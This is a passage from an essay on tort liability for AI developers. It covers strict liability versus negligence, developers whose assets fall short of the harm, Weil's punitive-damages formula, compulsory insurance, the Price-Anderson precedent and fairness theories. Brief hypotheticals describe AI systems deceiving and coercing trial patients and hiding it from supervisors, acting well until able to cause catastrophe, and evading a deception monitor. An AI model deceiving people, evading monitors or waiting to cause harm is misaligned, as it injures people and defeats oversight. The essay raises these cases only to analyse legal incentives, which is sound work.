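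Even perfect strict liability could produce too little searching, because one developer's search can also benefit others. Suppose that five developers face the same possible flaw, and that a single $100 million search would save each of them $39.6 million in expected costs. The search would be worthwhile because it would save $198 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, or a government could fund the research and publish the results. A developer that did search might prefer not to share what it found, since its competitors would then avoid the same damages without paying for the search.

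### Benefits that go to other people

Strict liability can also discourage developers from doing useful things, because they would pay for all the harm their models cause but collect only some of the benefits. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it is more sensitive to externalised benefits, meaning those that go to people other than whoever carries out the activity.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $30 million after all its other costs, bring other people $100 million in benefits they do not pay for, and cause $60 million of expected harm despite reasonable care. Society would gain $70 million. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $30 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence law, a court could count the benefits to other people when deciding whether the release was reasonable, and the developer could go ahead.

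Shavell's results do not refute this objection, because in his basic model the person who carries on an activity receives all its benefits. When other people benefit too, making the developer pay for all the harm no longer leads it to the best decision. The objection also applies to research, since a developer that abandons a model because of possible liability may never discover the medicines or safety methods the model would have led to.

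Shavell rejects the general argument that courts should confine strict liability because it might discourage useful activities. He and Weil would instead subsidize activities that have external benefits. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $30 million would make the release worthwhile for the developer and still give it a reason to reduce the harm. Under negligence law, the victims would in effect bear the loss so that other people could benefit.

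Subsidies answer the objection in principle, but a government would have to estimate the benefits of each activity and pay for them. Estimating the benefits of a general-purpose model would be difficult because the government would not know in advance how people would use it. Without the subsidy, strict liability would sometimes prevent worthwhile releases.

Negligence law has the opposite problem. If the model brought other people only $10 million in benefits, releasing it would leave society $20 million worse off. The developer would still earn $30 million and would release it unless it expected a court to find the release itself careless. Courts can do this but seldom have reason to. When a hazard is unidentified, the court would also leave its expected harm out of the calculation. The choice between strict liability and negligence therefore depends partly on whether developers' uncounted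 benefits are larger than their uncounted harms, and nobody can measure harms that have not yet been identified.

### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other industries give some idea of how companies respond to liability. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1999), Anna Alberini and David Austin compared records of accidents and toxic spills over time and across American states with different liability rules for hazardous waste, to see whether strict liability went with fewer releases. They and later researchers had to allow for the possibility that states adopted strict liability because they already had serious pollution. The effect varied, and company size seemed to matter, perhaps because small companies cannot pay for large spills.

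Even a clear fall in spills would be weak evidence that strict liability makes companies look for unidentified hazards, because these companies already knew that the chemicals were toxic and roughly how they could escape. The study tests whether strict liability makes companies handle known dangers more carefully, which is the easier part of the economic argument.

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore came closer to measuring investment in knowledge. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), they compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Higher liability costs went with more product innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the sample average, liability costs raised research and development spending relative to the size of the business by 15%.

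This finding counts against the view that liability simply stops innovation, but gives some support to the worry that very large damages might. The study did not separate the search for new dangers from other product research and did not compare strict liability with negligence. Manufacturers may have spent the money on redesigning products to prevent the kinds of injuries that had already led to lawsuits.

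A frontier developer could also face damages far larger than those in either study, and possibly larger than everything it owns. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) warns that liability may then not lead developers to take enough precaution if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend. The paper favours safety regulation in advance.

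## What happens when the harm exceeds what a developer can pay?

Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company loses nothing more if the accident gets worse. A developer worth $5 billion loses $5 billion whether its model causes $5 billion of harm or $200 billion. Liability therefore deters less than it should when the possible harm exceeds what the defendant can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Ramakrishnan thinks some kinds of misuse and malfunction could bankrupt even the richest AI developers.

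### A developer with $5 billion

In his example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% without precautions. A basic safety regime costing $10 million would cut it to 1%, an advanced regime costing $50 million would cut it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive regime costing $200 million would cut it to 0.1%.

The developer's expected costs follow from these figures. If it is strictly liable and buys the basic regime, it expects to pay

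$10 million + (1% × $5 billion) = $60 million.

| Safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost if the developer can lose at most $5 billion | Expected cost if it could pay the full $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

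A strictly liable developer therefore buys the basic regime, although it would buy the comprehensive one if it could pay for all the harm. Upgrading costs $190 million and prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm, but it saves this developer only $45 million in expected damages.

A developer also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller if it would go bankrupt anyway. In the earlier example, a slower release would have reduced the harm from an unknown flaw from $500 million to $200 million. A developer with only $200 million in assets would lose everything in either case, so it would not give up $15 million in sales to release the model slowly. This is a serious weakness for unidentified hazards, because general precautions such as a slower release may be the only ones available.

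Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives better incentives to a developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, because the developer can avoid liability altogether by taking reasonable care. He thinks it would have a significant reason to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's standard of care follows the reductions in risk.

His figures support this for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. If the court requires the advanced regime, complying costs the developer $50 million, less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic one. Complying with the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, so if the court requires that, the developer would rather buy the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. It would prefer to comply only if it had more than $30 billion in assets. Under strict liability, it would choose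 the comprehensive regime only if it had more than $37.5 billion, so negligence law has a modest advantage here.

The developer may not know what the court will require. Suppose it is sure that a court would find the basic regime careless, but unsure whether it would accept the advanced one. The developer will buy the advanced regime only if it puts the chance of acceptance above 60%. If the hazard is unidentified, the court will probably not require any precaution against it, so negligence law loses its advantage.

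Ramakrishnan also thinks that lawyers would have less influence inside a company under strict liability and would leave more decisions to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risks. Under negligence law, the company's chief lawyer can argue that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. His argument seems plausible for dangers that lawyers already know about.

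Under either rule, the victims of the catastrophe would receive little or no compensation. A strictly liable developer could pay at most 2.5% of their losses, and under negligence a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe them nothing.

### Moving dangerous work to small companies

A company can also arrange its business so that it has less to lose. If a chemical manufacturer moves its most dangerous process to a small, separately owned company, people injured by that process can usually collect only what the small company owns.

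In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that companies' attempts to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards that injure people many years after exposure, and measured how hazardous each industry was by its workers' exposure to carcinogens. The delay makes liability easier to avoid, because a small company may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Harm from AI could appear much sooner, so the effect might be weaker.

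A small company could not afford to train a frontier model, but it could run risky agents on someone else's model or fine-tune one whose weights are public. If only the company running the model is liable, a large developer could leave the most dangerous uses to customers with few assets. A statute can discourage this by keeping the original developer liable, as the ARCH Act would for catastrophic harm.

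### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that leaves no working courts. Even if the courts survived, a developer whose model had killed a million people could pay only a small part of the claims. Weil would instead make developers pay punitive damages for these risks when their models cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

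He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the developer owes $10 million in compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have caused $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk was

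0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, and the developer would pay $2.01 billion in total.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for each claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm that nobody could practically compensate, which is $2 billion in the example. C<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate. Each patient's share is therefore 1/100.

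E<sub>P</sub> measures how much preventing the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average E<sub>P</sub> across all compensable injuries.

For example, suppose the system deceived only 50 of the patients, while the other 50 suffered the same amount of harm because of an ordinary error in its dosage records. Precautions against deception might do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so E<sub>P</sub> is 1 for the deceived patients. Better record-keeping would do little, so E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2 for the others, and the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient would receive

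$2 billion × 1/100 × 1/0.6 = about $33.3 million,

and each of the others about $6.7 million. The developer still pays $2 billion in punitive damages, but most of it now depends on the injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

A patient with a $100,000 injury would receive far more than her loss. The extra damages are meant to change the developer's decisions, which depend on how much it pays and not on who receives the money. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil suggests that legislators could direct part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

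### Recklessness and the constitutional limit

Current American law would not allow this award in most cases. Under the Second Restatement, punitive damages require outrageous conduct, meaning an evil motive or reckless indifference to other people's rights. A developer that took reasonable care would not owe them, even if it was strictly liable for the patients' injuries. Weil would drop the requirement, because compensatory damages can deter too little even when nobody was reckless.

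Weil does not expect courts to agree. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he says courts did not follow Polinsky and Shavell's earlier argument that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a defendant escapes liability. One reason may be that courts also use punitive damages to express society's disapproval, which fits reckless conduct better than an accident nobody could have prevented. State legislatures could remove the requirement.

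The Constitution would still limit the punitive damages that a statute could allow. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), a jury had ordered an insurer to pay $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages for refusing in bad faith to settle a claim against a customer. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the punitive award, holding that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process.

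The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. At nine to one, the patients could collect $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the risk the developer was supposed to pay for.

The U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes allowed higher ratios of punitive to actual damages by considering harm that might have happened. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages. Four justices rejected the company's complaint that it had no warning the jury might rely on potential harm. But *State Farm* refers to potential harm "to the plaintiff", and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be other people. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit.

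Weil replies that the due process rules exist partly to give companies fair notice, which a statute announcing the formula in advance would provide. This is a good answer to the complaint about notice, but it does not settle whether a claimant may collect for a risk to millions of strangers. The Supreme Court might well rule that a claimant may not.

### Estimating the risk

Even if the law allowed these awards, a jury would still have to estimate N. Weil suggests that specialists list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the model is capable of each and how likely it would be to act on that capability. Adding up the expected harm from each gives a lower bound for N, because the specialists may have missed some. He would also consider broader signs of danger, such as a tendency to deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down.

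This method handles unidentified hazards poorly, because a route to harm that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total. Weil also defines N as the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the model, using the information the developer had or should have had. So even under strict liability, the amount a developer pays depends partly on what was foreseeable. Weil does propose a "capacious concept of foreseeability" for deciding which injuries fall within the scope of liability. A jury could be similarly generous when estimating N, but it would still need some evidence for its figure.

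The evidence may not narrow the award much. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the clinical trial example at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the award could be $2 billion or $20 million. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more mechanical rule, in which a jury counts how many of the listed warning signs apply and a fixed formula sets the damages. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and thinks some of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still need discretion.

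He answers worries about estimating the risk by arguing that regulators also have to estimate it to decide how strict to be, and must do so before the accident, when they know less than the jury will. He also argues that errors by individual juries are acceptable as long as juries are not biased on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

The second reply works only for awards the developer can afford. A developer with $5 billion pays the same whether the jury awards $5 billion or $50 billion. If juries sometimes award far too little and sometimes far too much, the high awards will not fully make up for the low ones.

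### Catastrophes without warning

Weil's remedy also depends on smaller accidents happening first. He defines C<sub>T</sub> as *expected* compensable harm, but he also writes that estimating it just means working out how much harm the system has actually done, which can be a very different amount.

Suppose the clinical trial system had a 20% chance of injuring the 100 patients when the developer deployed it. If C<sub>T</sub> is the harm that actually happened, the total punitive award is $2 billion, as in his example. But the developer had only a 20% chance of paying it, so its expected payment was $400 million for a $2 billion risk.

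If C<sub>T</sub> is instead the expected harm, it equals 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. Each patient's share is then 1/20 rather than 1/100, and the total award is $10 billion. The developer expects to pay 20% of that, which is the full $2 billion. So the formula makes the developer bear the whole risk only if C<sub>T</sub> means expected harm. But a developer with $5 billion cannot pay $10 billion, so it is again judgment-proof.

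Weil acknowledges a limit that follows from this calculation. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, the limit is ten times that loss. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, so these limits would be $10 trillion and $100 billion.

Human extinction would cause more harm than a developer's assets and insurance could cover. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so eight billion deaths would come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $80 billion, eight times the largest insurance policy.

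Weil stresses that warning accidents don't have to happen for liability to influence developers. Developers who expect to pay for each one may take enough care to prevent both the warning accidents and the catastrophe. But the most dangerous kind of system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, leaving no earlier accident to sue over. If such cases proved likely, Weil would want other policies, such as government approval before release.

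A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it adds a monitor that catches a model deceiving patients but cannot detect a model that waits for a better opportunity. The formula reduces the reward for preventing only the small accidents, because the developer still owes punitive damages based on N if even one related injury occurs. But if the monitor prevents every compensable injury, nobody can sue, and the developer pays nothing for a catastrophic risk that has not changed. Weil recognises that his proposal could fail this way. E<sub>P</sub> and E<sub>A</sub> do not solve the problem, since they only divide the damages among the injured people.

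### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to insure their models, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. This would be a kind of licence, but the regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the cover accordingly, rather than approve or refuse the model.

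Insurance can make more money available to victims and give the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in the decision to deploy. Weil expects an insurer to restrain a developer whose managers do not believe their model is dangerous, because insurers lose money when they underestimate risks.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a policy covering the full $200 billion would give the developer the right incentive if the premium matched the expected harm. The insurer would charge $2 billion with the basic regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime. But if the developer can buy only $10 billion of cover, it and its insurer together can lose at most $15 billion. The expected costs are then $160 million with the basic regime, $125 million with the advanced one and $215 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer chooses the advanced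 regime. That regime is safer than the one it would choose without insurance but leaves five times the risk of the comprehensive regime.

This also assumes the insurer can tell the regimes apart. If it charges every developer the same premium, a developer gains little by spending more on safety.

An insurance requirement does not replace liability, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If a developer owes nothing for an unforeseeable harm, its insurer owes nothing either. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* accordingly recommends both strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

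Insurers may not want to sell liability cover to AI developers. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, most business liability policies are assumed to cover activities involving AI, but insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses at renewal. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes a more mixed market, in which some insurers are excluding AI after growing losses while specialists and start-ups offer to fill the gaps. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining it. Insuring a business that uses a chatbot is also a much smaller commitment than insuring a developer whose model could cause a catastrophe.

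Insurers can cover a hazard they have not identified, because a policy can promise to pay whatever the customer owes for injuries, whatever their cause. American insurers sold such broad policies for decades and later had to pay enormous asbestos claims that they had not allowed for in their premiums. They then added exclusions for asbestos and pollution. A hazard may therefore be easiest to insure before anyone suspects it, but the premium will not reflect the danger and so will not encourage precautions against it.

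An insurer that suspects unknown dangers can charge more, cap its payouts or require general safeguards such as isolating agents from outside networks. But it cannot calculate a reliable premium without some idea of how frequent and how large losses will be. AI makes this harder because many customers may use the same model, so a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once.

Insurers can also go bankrupt. If an insurer with $20 billion sold $200 billion of cover, it would have the same reason as the developer to ignore the worst outcomes, and its premiums might be too low. A regulator would have to make sure the insurer could pay. Compulsory insurance would also be hard to combine with Weil's punitive damages, because some states, including California and New York, do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

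### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear power companies to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At the time, private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress made operators buy that coverage, promised another $500 million of public money, and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. Since 2024, the operator of a large plant has had to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its large reactors, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds roughly $15 billion. The companies' liability ends there, apart from a possible 5% surcharge, and Congress must decide how to compensate any remaining victims. In 2024 Congress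 extended the scheme to 2065.

For serious accidents, the Act can also require operators to give up the defence that they were careful, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Its supporters can therefore cite it as a working combination of near-strict liability, compulsory insurance and shared responsibility. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses the nuclear example to argue that AI law should assign liability clearly and require insurance. Trout thinks this would direct money towards risk modelling and safer design, but does not see it as a substitute for regulation.

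Weil thinks the cap makes the Act a bad model for AI. In his view, the cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes, because the companies do not pay for harm above the cap. He also argues that regulators don't need liability to make nuclear plants safe because they already know how to do it, whereas nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

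His criticism of the cap is strongest when a developer or its insurers could pay more than the capped amount. If they could not, removing the cap would change little, because bankruptcy would limit what the developer paid. Legislators could avoid much of the problem by requiring a fixed amount of insurance without capping liability. Developers would then have money set aside for victims, and the richest developers would still have a reason to prevent harm that exceeds their insurance.

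The Act's shared payments weaken a company's own reason to be careful, because the company that causes an accident pays only part of the cost. But they also give each company a reason to make sure its competitors run their plants safely, because it may have to pay for their accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares lessons from their mistakes.

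An essay in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability" for frontier AI companies. If each developer had to help pay for its competitors' catastrophes, it would have a reason to tell them about a newly discovered flaw. Monitoring each other would be harder than in the nuclear industry, where local electricity companies seldom take one another's customers. An AI developer that let a rival inspect its unreleased models could give away its most valuable work.

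## Is it fair to charge a developer for what no one could have known?

A developer that could pay for all the harm its models cause might still object that making it pay is unfair. If nobody could have known that synthetic speech disables a heart implant, having to compensate the patient looks like a penalty for bad luck. *Just Strict Liability* (Tilley, 2022) observes that scholars who think tort law exists to right wrongs have never managed to explain strict liability, because it makes people pay even when they acted reasonably. Most of these scholars have left the subject to economists.

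### The case for leaving the loss where it falls

The objection has three premises:

1. Making people pay compensation treats them as wrongdoers.
2. Nobody does wrong by failing to avoid a harm that nobody could have known about.
3. If nobody did wrong, the loss should stay with the person who suffered it.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, defended the third premise in *The Common Law* (1881). He thought the state needed a good reason to move a loss from one person to another, because doing so takes trouble and expense. He saw no sense in charging people for accidents they could not have guarded against, since people have to act and their activity mostly benefits the public. If the state wanted to help the unlucky, it could insure everyone. Holmes also supported a version of the second premise, that a person who has no chance to foresee a consequence has not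 really chosen it.

Holmes does not support the first premise. He accepted that courts judge everyone by the standard of an ordinary prudent person, so a naturally clumsy person must pay for harm he causes even if he did his best. Negligence law therefore already makes some blameless people pay.

The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib makes a similar objection in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) without relying on blame. He argues that a reason for liability must apply to both parties at once. Negligence meets this test because the defendant created an unreasonable risk and the claimant suffered from that risk. Strict liability, in his view, protects the claimant against any harmful interference and gives no weight to the defendant's freedom to act. He also rejects the opposite rule, under which a defendant who did his personal best would owe nothing, because it ignores the claimant. He accepts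 strict liability for very dangerous activities only as an extension of fault, which would hardly help a claimant harmed by a danger nobody had recognised.

The first premise is the easiest to reject. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the ship battered the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500. The case shows that people can owe compensation without deserving blame. But the crew knew the ship might damage the dock, so the case doesn't show that people can owe compensation for a harm they could not have known about.

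The third premise looks weaker when we consider the victim. The patient could not have known of the danger either, and unlike the developer, she made no decision that created it. One of them has to bear the loss, so leaving it with her also burdens an innocent person. Holmes's point about expense is a reason not to move losses without good cause, but his opponents think there is good cause here.

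### Risks that run only one way

George Fletcher, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), argued that people deserve compensation when someone exposes them to a risk greater than and different in kind from the risks they impose on that person. Two pilots flying near each other create roughly equal risks, so after a collision, one must prove the other was careless to be compensated. A homeowner poses no such danger to a pilot, so if a plane crashes into his house, he should be compensated however carefully the pilot flew.

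Like the homeowner, the clinic whose vaccines spoiled does nothing that could harm the developer in a similar way. The heart-implant patient also imposed no comparable risk on the developer. But before her injury, nobody could have known that the speech software was more dangerous to her than a radio, so a court would need hindsight to find that the developer exposed her to a greater risk than she posed to it.

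Fletcher also separated whether a victim deserves compensation from whether it is fair to make this defendant pay it. He treated unavoidable ignorance as a possible excuse on the second question. His theory may therefore support the patient's claim to compensation from someone without justifying a claim against the developer.

### Luck and profit

Tony Honoré's *Responsibility and Luck* (1988) compares acting to placing a bet. People take credit for good results even when luck helped, as when a scientist wins a prize for a partly accidental discovery, so they must also accept responsibility for bad results. Honoré thought this fair as long as people are generally capable of acting successfully, so that they gain more than they lose over time.

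His argument fits unidentified hazards quite well. Suppose the inaudible patterns in synthetic speech had turned out to steady irregular heartbeats. The developer would have sold the software to hospitals and kept the profits, even though nobody could have foreseen them. It's hard to see why the developer should keep those profits but not have to pay for injuries to patients that were just as unforeseeable.

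However, Honoré did not think that responsibility for an outcome was enough to create a legal duty to pay. He also required something such as fault or an activity that carries a special risk of harm. If the special risk must be one that people could recognise, the patient is in the same position as under the common law. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry also argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had the capacity to foresee and avoid it.

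Gregory Keating relies more directly on profit. In *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (2001) and other work, he argues that those who benefit from imposing a risk should bear the costs of the accidents that result. On this view, any wrong lies in keeping the benefits while leaving the victim with the injury. A company can also spread the loss. A $4 million injury costs 20 million subscribers 20 cents each, while a single victim might lose everything she owns.

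The patient needs no evidence of foresight to make this argument, because the developer earned money from synthetic speech whether or not it knew of the danger. The argument therefore deals better with unidentified hazards than Fletcher's theory does. But if the injuries appear twenty years later, the subscribers and shareholders at that time will pay for benefits that earlier ones enjoyed. Keating's principle also fits less easily where most of the benefits go to the public, as Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence assumes. In that case fairness might favour a compensation fund paid for by taxpayers, much as Holmes suggested.

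### Handing a task to something that cannot care

Tilley gives a different answer, because she thinks the defendant in a strict liability case has done something wrong. People normally avoid injuring each other by noticing who is nearby, predicting how they are likely to act, and adjusting. Someone who hands a task to dynamite or an algorithm gives up this ability. Even if doing so is efficient and rarely hurts anyone, Tilley argues, replacing human attention in this way treats other people as unworthy of real care.

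She therefore argues for negligence when a machine assists a person, since a driver using a system that helps with steering still controls the car, and for strict liability when the machine replaces the person, as when nobody is driving. The clinic's case closely fits the second category, because the company's customer had given software the job of a human caretaker, who might have wondered what was in the refrigerators.

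On Tilley's account, the wrong happens when someone delegates the task. It does not depend on knowing what will go wrong, so her theory seems to cover unidentified hazards. But the heart-implant patient may not have lost anything that human care would have provided. A person reading aloud to the patient could have stopped when she looked ill. If the implant failed hours later, human attention would not have helped, because no human knew of the danger. It seems odd to base liability on the absence of care that would have made no difference.

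The theory might also cover lifts, thermostats and most other automatic machines, although Tilley adds community acceptance as a limit. And the person who delegates is often not the developer. OpenAI is plainly the one replacing human judgement when it runs its own agents, but if a hospital buys an agent to manage its wards, the hospital is more plausibly the one doing so.

### Can a developer answer for acting in ignorance?

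A developer might be answerable for harm it could not foresee because it knew that its model might behave unpredictably. Holmes's argument assumes that a person who cannot foresee a consequence has made no choice about it. But a developer that releases a model after earlier ones behaved in ways nobody predicted has chosen to expose other people to that risk without giving them a say.

Negligence law already covers a developer that should have run more tests. The harder case is a developer that ran every sensible test and released the model knowing that some uncertainty remained. Even if that was the right decision, it can be fair for the developer to bear the consequences, as it is for an investor who makes a reasonable bet and loses. Unlike the investor, the developer also put other people's safety at risk.

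Knowing that a product might have undiscovered effects cannot alone make it fair to hold the seller liable for them, since anyone who sells a new medicine or building material knows this. Frontier developers differ in degree, because they discover what their systems can do only after training them. The tannery in *Cambridge Water* had much less reason than they do to think it was taking a risk.

What the developer did not understand also matters. In the clinic's case, the developer knew it could not predict how its agent would pursue a goal, and the harm came from that uncertainty. In the patient's case, the injury came from a physical effect of sound on an implant, and an ordinary speech program that engineers fully understood might have done the same. If so, the developer's admission that it did not understand its model would have little to do with her injury. The connection would be much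 closer if the model had learned to produce the patterns during training, for reasons nobody could explain.

### What New Jersey and California decided

Courts have had to decide whether ignorance excuses a manufacturer, most directly in American product liability cases over asbestos and drugs. The claimants said the manufacturer should have warned them.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers with asbestos-related diseases, and the survivors of workers who had died, sued the manufacturers. The companies argued that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold the asbestos, which American lawyers call the "state of the art" defence. The New Jersey Supreme Court did not allow this defence. According to New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2020), a history of the state's law, the court reasoned that "culpability is irrelevant" in strict liability and that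 the product was unsafe whatever scientists knew at the time.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2020) sets out the three policy reasons behind the ruling:

- Spreading the cost among those who make, distribute and buy products is better than leaving it with sick workers.
- Companies that must pay for undiscovered hazards have a reason to invest in safety research.
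- A manufacturer should not escape liability because its own earlier neglect of research left a hazard unknown.

Environmental Law Reporter's digest *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983) adds that, under the ruling, juries don't have to decide the confusing question of what scientists could have discovered.

The first reason resembles Keating's argument and applies to any hazard. The third does not apply to a hazard that no amount of research would have revealed, because it assumes that the manufacturer could have found the danger if it had tried. The facts were also a poor test of the court's rule about undiscoverable dangers, because the danger may already have been known. *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* records a substantial dispute about what the companies knew, and a federal judge in Texas had dated the industry's knowledge to the mid-1930s.

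Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because she took an antibiotic as a small child. Her father, a doctor, said he had given her Lederle's drug Declomycin from 1960 to 1963. Lederle said it had not known about the side effect. The court held that a drug company must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, because a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing".

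The court still made ignorance hard to prove. It put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which has better access to the science, and held it to the standard of an expert who keeps up with research and listens to complaints from doctors. A company that learns of a danger later must take reasonable steps to tell its customers. Lederle had written to the federal drug regulator in November 1962 proposing a warning for all its drugs of this type, yet it sold Declomycin without one for most of 1963. The court found overwhelming evidence that Lederle knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and ordered a new trial.

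*Feldman* confined *Beshada* to its circumstances rather than overruling it. The New Jersey Supreme Court confirmed in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1984) that *Beshada* applied to all pending asbestos cases, and it still relied on *Beshada* in *Whelan* in 2020. The court gave little reason for treating asbestos differently, except to say that Declomycin belonged to a class of drugs vital to health and that the asbestos companies might have had early signs of danger. Asbestos manufacturers challenged the special rule, but the federal district court in New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that it did not violate their constitutional right to equal protection.

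California allowed the defence that a risk was unknowable even in an asbestos case. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), a man with asbestosis argued that the manufacturers should have warned him. The California Supreme Court required proof that the risk was known or knowable when the companies sold their products, because otherwise a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. The court still distinguished this rule from negligence, since a company that knew of a risk could be strictly liable for not warning of it even if a reasonable manufacturer would have thought it too small to mention.

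In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*, Justice Mosk worried that the California Supreme Court was abandoning the pure form of strict liability it had pioneered. He later wrote the court's opinion applying the *Anderson* test to prescription drugs.

*Feldman* and *Anderson* are less damaging to strict liability for AI than they first appear, because both concern failure to warn. Nobody can warn of a danger without knowing about it, so requiring knowledge makes sense in such cases. Justice Broussard stressed this narrow basis in a separate opinion (Broussard, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*). Liability under a statute like the ARCH Act would not rest on a failure to warn, and a company can pay for an injury that it could not have predicted. The worry about turning companies into insurers also applies to AI, but whether it counts as an objection depends on whether the company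 or the victim should bear the risk, and Keating and Holmes disagree about that.

### Germany's answer after thalidomide

Germany's legislators made drug companies carry much of that risk. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took in the late 1950s and early 1960s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Under ordinary German law, the families had to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. In 1976 parliament passed a statute so that victims of a future drug disaster would not have to.

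Under *Liability for damages caused by medicinal products*, a chapter of Germany's Medicinal Products Act, the company that put a drug on the market must pay compensation if the drug kills or substantially injures someone. One ground for liability is that the drug, when used as intended, has harmful effects beyond what medical science considers tolerable. The company cannot defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered those effects when it sold the drug. For other products, European law normally allows this defence, known as the development-risk defence.

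The statute does not make companies pay for every unexpected side effect. A court can ask whether the drug would have been acceptable if people had known about the effect from the start, much as under the hindsight rule that Ben-Shahar examined. A cancer drug that saves many lives may still be tolerable after doctors discover that it sometimes damages the heart, but a sleeping pill with little benefit would not be tolerable if it caused the same damage.

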